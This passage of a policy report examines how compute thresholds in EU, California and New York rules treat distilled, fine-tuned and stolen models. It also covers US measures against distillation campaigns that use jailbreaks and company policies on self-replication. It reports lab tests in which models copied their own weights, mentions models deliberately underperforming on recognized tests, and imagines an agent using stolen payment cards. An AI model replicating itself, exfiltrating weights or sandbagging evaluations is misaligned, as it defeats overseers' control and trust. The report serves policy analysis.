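For the 10^25 threshold, the European Commission counts all the compute that contributed to a model's abilities. If a developer trains on non-public text that another model wrote, the compute used to write it counts, including the compute for any text the developer discarded. If a model writes 100 answers and the developer trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. A developer that starts from existing weights must also add the compute used to produce them.

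The total leaves out the compute used to generate publicly available synthetic text, because a developer may be unable to tell that text from other public text. It also leaves out experiments that only informed the researchers. For a distilled model, the total includes the compute used to generate the teacher model's answers but not the compute used to train the teacher.

The rule is stricter for a company that distills its own model. The Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pretraining run as the same model, including versions made by distillation. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) reads this to mean that a smaller version keeps the larger one's classification. On that reading, a rival's student model trained on the larger model's answers would not inherit the classification.

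Someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as training the original did. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that this excludes most fine-tuning. For a student model trained by an outsider, the "original" is the base model whose weights the student started from. The one-third rule does not take the teacher model into account, even though the teacher supplied the student's skill.

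### The 30-billion-parameter student under each rule

For the student model whose compute was estimated earlier, training the base model took 5.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Fine-tuning it on the example model's text took 7.2 × 10^22 FLOP, and generating that text took 4 × 10^22 FLOP.

| Rule | Threshold | The student's figure | Covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU presumption of systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP | 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP | No |
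| EU rule for modified models | A third of the base model's compute, or 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 7.2 × 10^22 FLOP | No |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP | No |
| New York's distillation clause, as passed | Over $5 million, with a teacher above 10^26 FLOP | At most $213,000, with a teacher at 9 × 10^24 FLOP | No |

The student is just over halfway to the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold, and almost all of its total comes from the base model. If the Commission also counted the teacher's training, the student's total would be 1.45 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the threshold. But that rule would be hard to apply, because outsiders usually don't know how much compute went into an API model. It would also cover small academic projects that train on a frontier model's answers.

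To become a provider under the one-third rule, the rebuilder would have to fine-tune on 10 trillion tokens, 25 times as many as in the example. But if the rebuilder can't find out or estimate how much compute was used to train the base model, and the base model isn't in the systemic-risk class, the threshold drops to a third of 10^23 FLOP. The student's fine-tuning uses more than twice that, so the rebuilder would be a provider, though it would only have to document its own changes and training data. A rebuilder thus has fewer duties if the base model's developer has published its token count.

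The New York clause is the only one of these rules that mentions distillation, but the student's training cost falls far below its $5 million floor, so the clause would not cover this student even if it survived the amendments. Much larger students would also fall below the floor. If Alibaba had trained a model with 50 billion active parameters on 3.8 trillion tokens, the top of the range estimated earlier for its exchanges with Claude, the training would have cost about $2.2 million at the rental price used earlier. A $5 million floor would mostly apply to big companies making cheaper versions of their own models.

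### Copies and the duty to report them

Copying a model doesn't change its legal classification. A model that took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train is still above the EU threshold when a thief runs it. But the developer, who has the legal duties, no longer controls that copy, and making ten more copies doesn't add to the training compute counted toward the threshold.

The laws treat copying mainly as an incident to report. Providers of models in the EU's top class must track and report serious incidents, which under the Commission's guidelines include the "(self-)exfiltration of model parameters". This wording covers both theft and a model moving its own weights, whether or not anyone is harmed. SB 53 is much narrower, counting a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. The bill that passed in New York fell between the two, covering the theft or escape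 of weights when the event gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

A report can lead to a search for the copy, but these duties apply only to models above the thresholds. The models that copied their own weights in laboratory tests were small. Training a model the size of one of them, Qwen3.6-27B, with 27 billion parameters, on 30 trillion tokens would take 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP, about half of the EU threshold and a twentieth of California's. Qwen3.6-27B's weights are also public, so a copy of them isn't stolen.

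### The number ages in two directions

The EU's negotiators settled on a threshold of 10^25 in 2023. By April 2026, Bertuzzi had reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that tens of models would soon pass it and that experts and EU governments had urged an update. The Commission can change the number without a new law but had not committed to doing so. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities and gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk.

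The complaint in Brussels is that the threshold covers too many models, because developers use more compute every year. But better training methods reduce the compute needed for a given skill, so the threshold can also miss capable models. At the two rates of progress given earlier, a skill that took 10^25 FLOP in late 2023 would now take about 2.2 × 10^24 or 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP. A regulator therefore can't use a single threshold to keep covering both the same few companies, which requires raising it, and the same abilities, which requires lowering it.

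Models with similar abilities can now differ widely in training compute. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 are nearly equal in skill, but by the Epoch AI estimates given earlier, the EU threshold falls between them. California's threshold is above both.

### The case for keeping thresholds

Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that a student model needs a teacher model. If a dangerous new ability first appears in a model trained with enormous compute, its developer has to test and secure that model before anyone can distill it. This argument works when the threshold covers the teacher. The threshold would not have covered the example model, at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, unless reinforcement learning and synthetic data added another 11%. The legal duties also stay with the teacher's developer, and refusals carry over poorly to students, so a student can have the dangerous ability without the safeguards the law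 required for its teacher.

Distilled models also tend to trail the frontier, which gives regulators and defenders some time. But in November, a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on competition with China concluded that Americans can no longer assume a safe lead of six months in cybersecurity. The report cites an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which had been judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Removing the Zhipu model's safeguards would cost a few thousand dollars in compute. Five months gives companies some warning, but not much time to replace old software.

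Running many copies of a model takes chips, however much compute its training used. This is another defense of training thresholds, and a good reason for governments to pay attention to chips. But it better supports controls on computing power in general, because a threshold on training FLOP doesn't count the copies anyone runs.

The best argument for compute thresholds is that they are only a first filter. A company can calculate its compute years before anyone agrees on how to measure dangerous abilities, and most companies will then know that the rule doesn't apply to them. The EU rule allows for corrections, because providers can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. Whether the filter works for distilled models depends on how readily the Commission designates them. California's SB 53 gives officials no similar power over individual models,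 although it requires a yearly review of its definitions from 2027.

### Measures aimed at extraction

The US government started to address distillation directly on April 23, 2026, when the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued NSTM-4, a memorandum to the heads of federal departments. Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026) summarizes it as describing industrial-scale distillation campaigns, mainly from China, that use proxy accounts and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. AP's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026) reports that the government promised to help American companies identify the campaigns. According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), the memorandum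 acknowledges that the resulting models lack the full capabilities of the originals. IAPS thinks the memorandum also needs specific ways to hold the companies behind the campaigns accountable.

Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) describes H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill in Congress. It would require the government to assess extraction campaigns and publish a list of those responsible, and it would allow sanctions against them. The bill would protect only closed American models. Companies on the list could also be added to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organizations that need a license to receive American technology.

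The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the bill on April 22. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimated that it would cost $35 million through 2031 if Congress provides the money. The bill was still not law in mid-November, when Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) urged Congress to pass it. A milder bipartisan proposal from October would have federal officials write guidance and bring companies together to work on their defenses, according to Johnson's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026).

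Critics of H.R. 8283 object to its definition of extraction, which relies heavily on breaches of a company's terms of service, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026). These terms are private contracts that differ between companies and change often, so a company could alter what the government punishes by changing its terms. The critics would limit the law to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. They also want a public summary of the evidence against each company on the list, because otherwise the government could end up relying on what AI companies disclose. That demand seems reasonable, since outsiders have been able to check little of the evidence so far.

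It is also unclear how much a listing would achieve. Hansen expects it to make American companies refuse requests from listed firms. CNAS is less hopeful because the Commerce Department hasn't treated API access as covered by its export rules, so a listing might not stop an American company from answering a listed firm's prompts. CNAS therefore wants the president to ban such services by emergency order. The department may be changing its approach. Mills (2026) reports in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* that the department told Anthropic in June to obtain export licenses for its Mythos and Fable models.

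*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by October 15 the US government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation. Zhipu, which was already on the list, still released the model that worried the House committees.

Toner warned the Senate against concentrating on distillation. If companies strictly limit suspicious use, they will also block honest customers, and the effort could divert resources from stopping hackers and disloyal employees, who can steal the actual weights. She preferred measures that help against all three threats, such as sharing intelligence about attackers.

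None of these measures was designed for an AI agent acting alone. The threat of losing an export license would not deter an agent that uses stolen payment cards to collect training data, because it has no license, but stricter account checks might still stop it.

### Whether distillation defeats chip export controls

The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China to limit the AI systems that Chinese companies can build. FDD Action's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), a statement from an advocacy group that supports the bill, calls distillation a loophole in those restrictions. A Chinese developer that trains a model on Claude's answers benefits from chips it was not allowed to buy. IAPS also wants the government to address chip access and distillation together.

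CNAS agrees that distillation saves Chinese developers scarce computing power, but it wants to keep and strengthen the chip controls because a company still needs chips to train on the teacher model's answers and to serve the finished model to customers. The numbers for the 30-billion-parameter student are consistent with this argument. Training the student takes about 50,000 hours on an H100. At one byte per parameter, it fits on a single chip, so six copies running for a year use about as much chip time as the training did. A service with thousands of chips would use that much within days.

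Distillation therefore weakens chip controls much more as a way to keep an ability out of China than as a way to limit how widely Chinese companies can use it. How much this matters depends on the ability. A few copies of a model may be enough to find flaws in a power company's software, but automating a large part of an economy would take millions.

### Replication in company safety policies

AI companies' own policies set thresholds for a model's abilities, not its training compute, and require stronger safeguards when a model reaches one. Air and colleagues, who ran the Palisade experiment, point out that Anthropic removed replication from the thresholds for its ASL-3 safeguards, and that OpenAI moved it to a category for further research. The companies' documents confirm both changes.

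Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, treated early signs of autonomous replication as a reason to apply ASL-3. The October 2024 version replaced that threshold with a checkpoint, which a model reaches when it can do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Reaching it leads to more testing and faster preparation, but doesn't automatically trigger stronger safeguards. Anthropic described this level of autonomy as a stage on the way to two more serious dangers. One was a model that greatly speeds up AI research, for which the policy set a formal threshold. The other was a model that earns money and spends it on running copies of itself that are hard to shut down.

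OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, gave its highest risk rating for autonomy to a model that could survive and replicate without help, or that could get its own weights past the company's security. In April 2025, OpenAI made "autonomous replication and adaptation" a research category because it judged that replication did not yet meet the new framework's criteria for tracking an ability. The ability must be measurable and plausibly able to cause severe harm of a new kind, and the harm must be sudden or impossible to undo. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework had a threshold for a model that could acquire resources and run further copies of itself on rented hardware, but the February 2025 version left it out.

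The companies reasonably argue that replication does little damage by itself. A copy that can't earn money, avoid detection or do anything harmful does little more than use electricity. The Claude and GPT agents in the Palisade experiment only installed Qwen on a rented server, and it would be strange for a company to tighten its safeguards because its model can do that.

But relying on AI research ability as the warning sign assumes that it arrives before self-replication or at the same time. The 2026 tests suggest this is wrong for small models. Qwen3.6-27B made a chain of working copies, and nobody thinks it could take over a leading company's research. OpenAI's doubts about measuring self-replication are also harder to sustain than in 2025, because several groups have since tested the whole process, though on easy targets.

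The change matters less at Anthropic and OpenAI than at companies that publish weights. A frontier API model can copy itself only if it gets hold of its weights, which both companies have other reasons to guard. The developer of a small open-weight model cannot guard the weights after publishing them, so it makes sense to test the model for replication before release. But a policy that has dropped the threshold no longer requires anyone to act on the result.

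### Limiting ability instead of compute

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. For the measurement, they suggested an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, which is to use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

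perplexity = e^L

L is the cross-entropy from the distillation scaling law, so lower values are again better. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

A limit of this kind would avoid several of the problems with counting compute. The test measures only the finished model, so it doesn't matter whether the developer trained that model from scratch, distilled it or used a method that needs less compute. A copy gets the same score as the original. The limit wouldn't need to change each time training became more efficient.

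Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, whose 2020 paper introduced the rules of thumb for compute used throughout this report, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the idea, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. He also thought companies could easily game the measure, and that using it would push them toward more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at tasks without making it better at predicting text.

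The distillation experiments support his first objection. Training on 1,000 worked solutions nearly doubled s1's score on a mathematics competition. Such a small set of examples probably did very little to improve its predictions of ordinary text, so a perplexity limit would hardly have registered the change. A developer could also easily game the measure by training a model to make poor predictions on the kind of text that the test uses.

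Benchmarks of particular skills would catch a student like s1, and the European Commission has said it may use them in future to decide which models count as general-purpose. But developers can tune models to public tests, and a model may deliberately do worse if it recognizes a test. Testing also requires access to the model. A company that has signed an agreement can provide access, but someone running a stolen copy or a secretly distilled student has no reason to do so.
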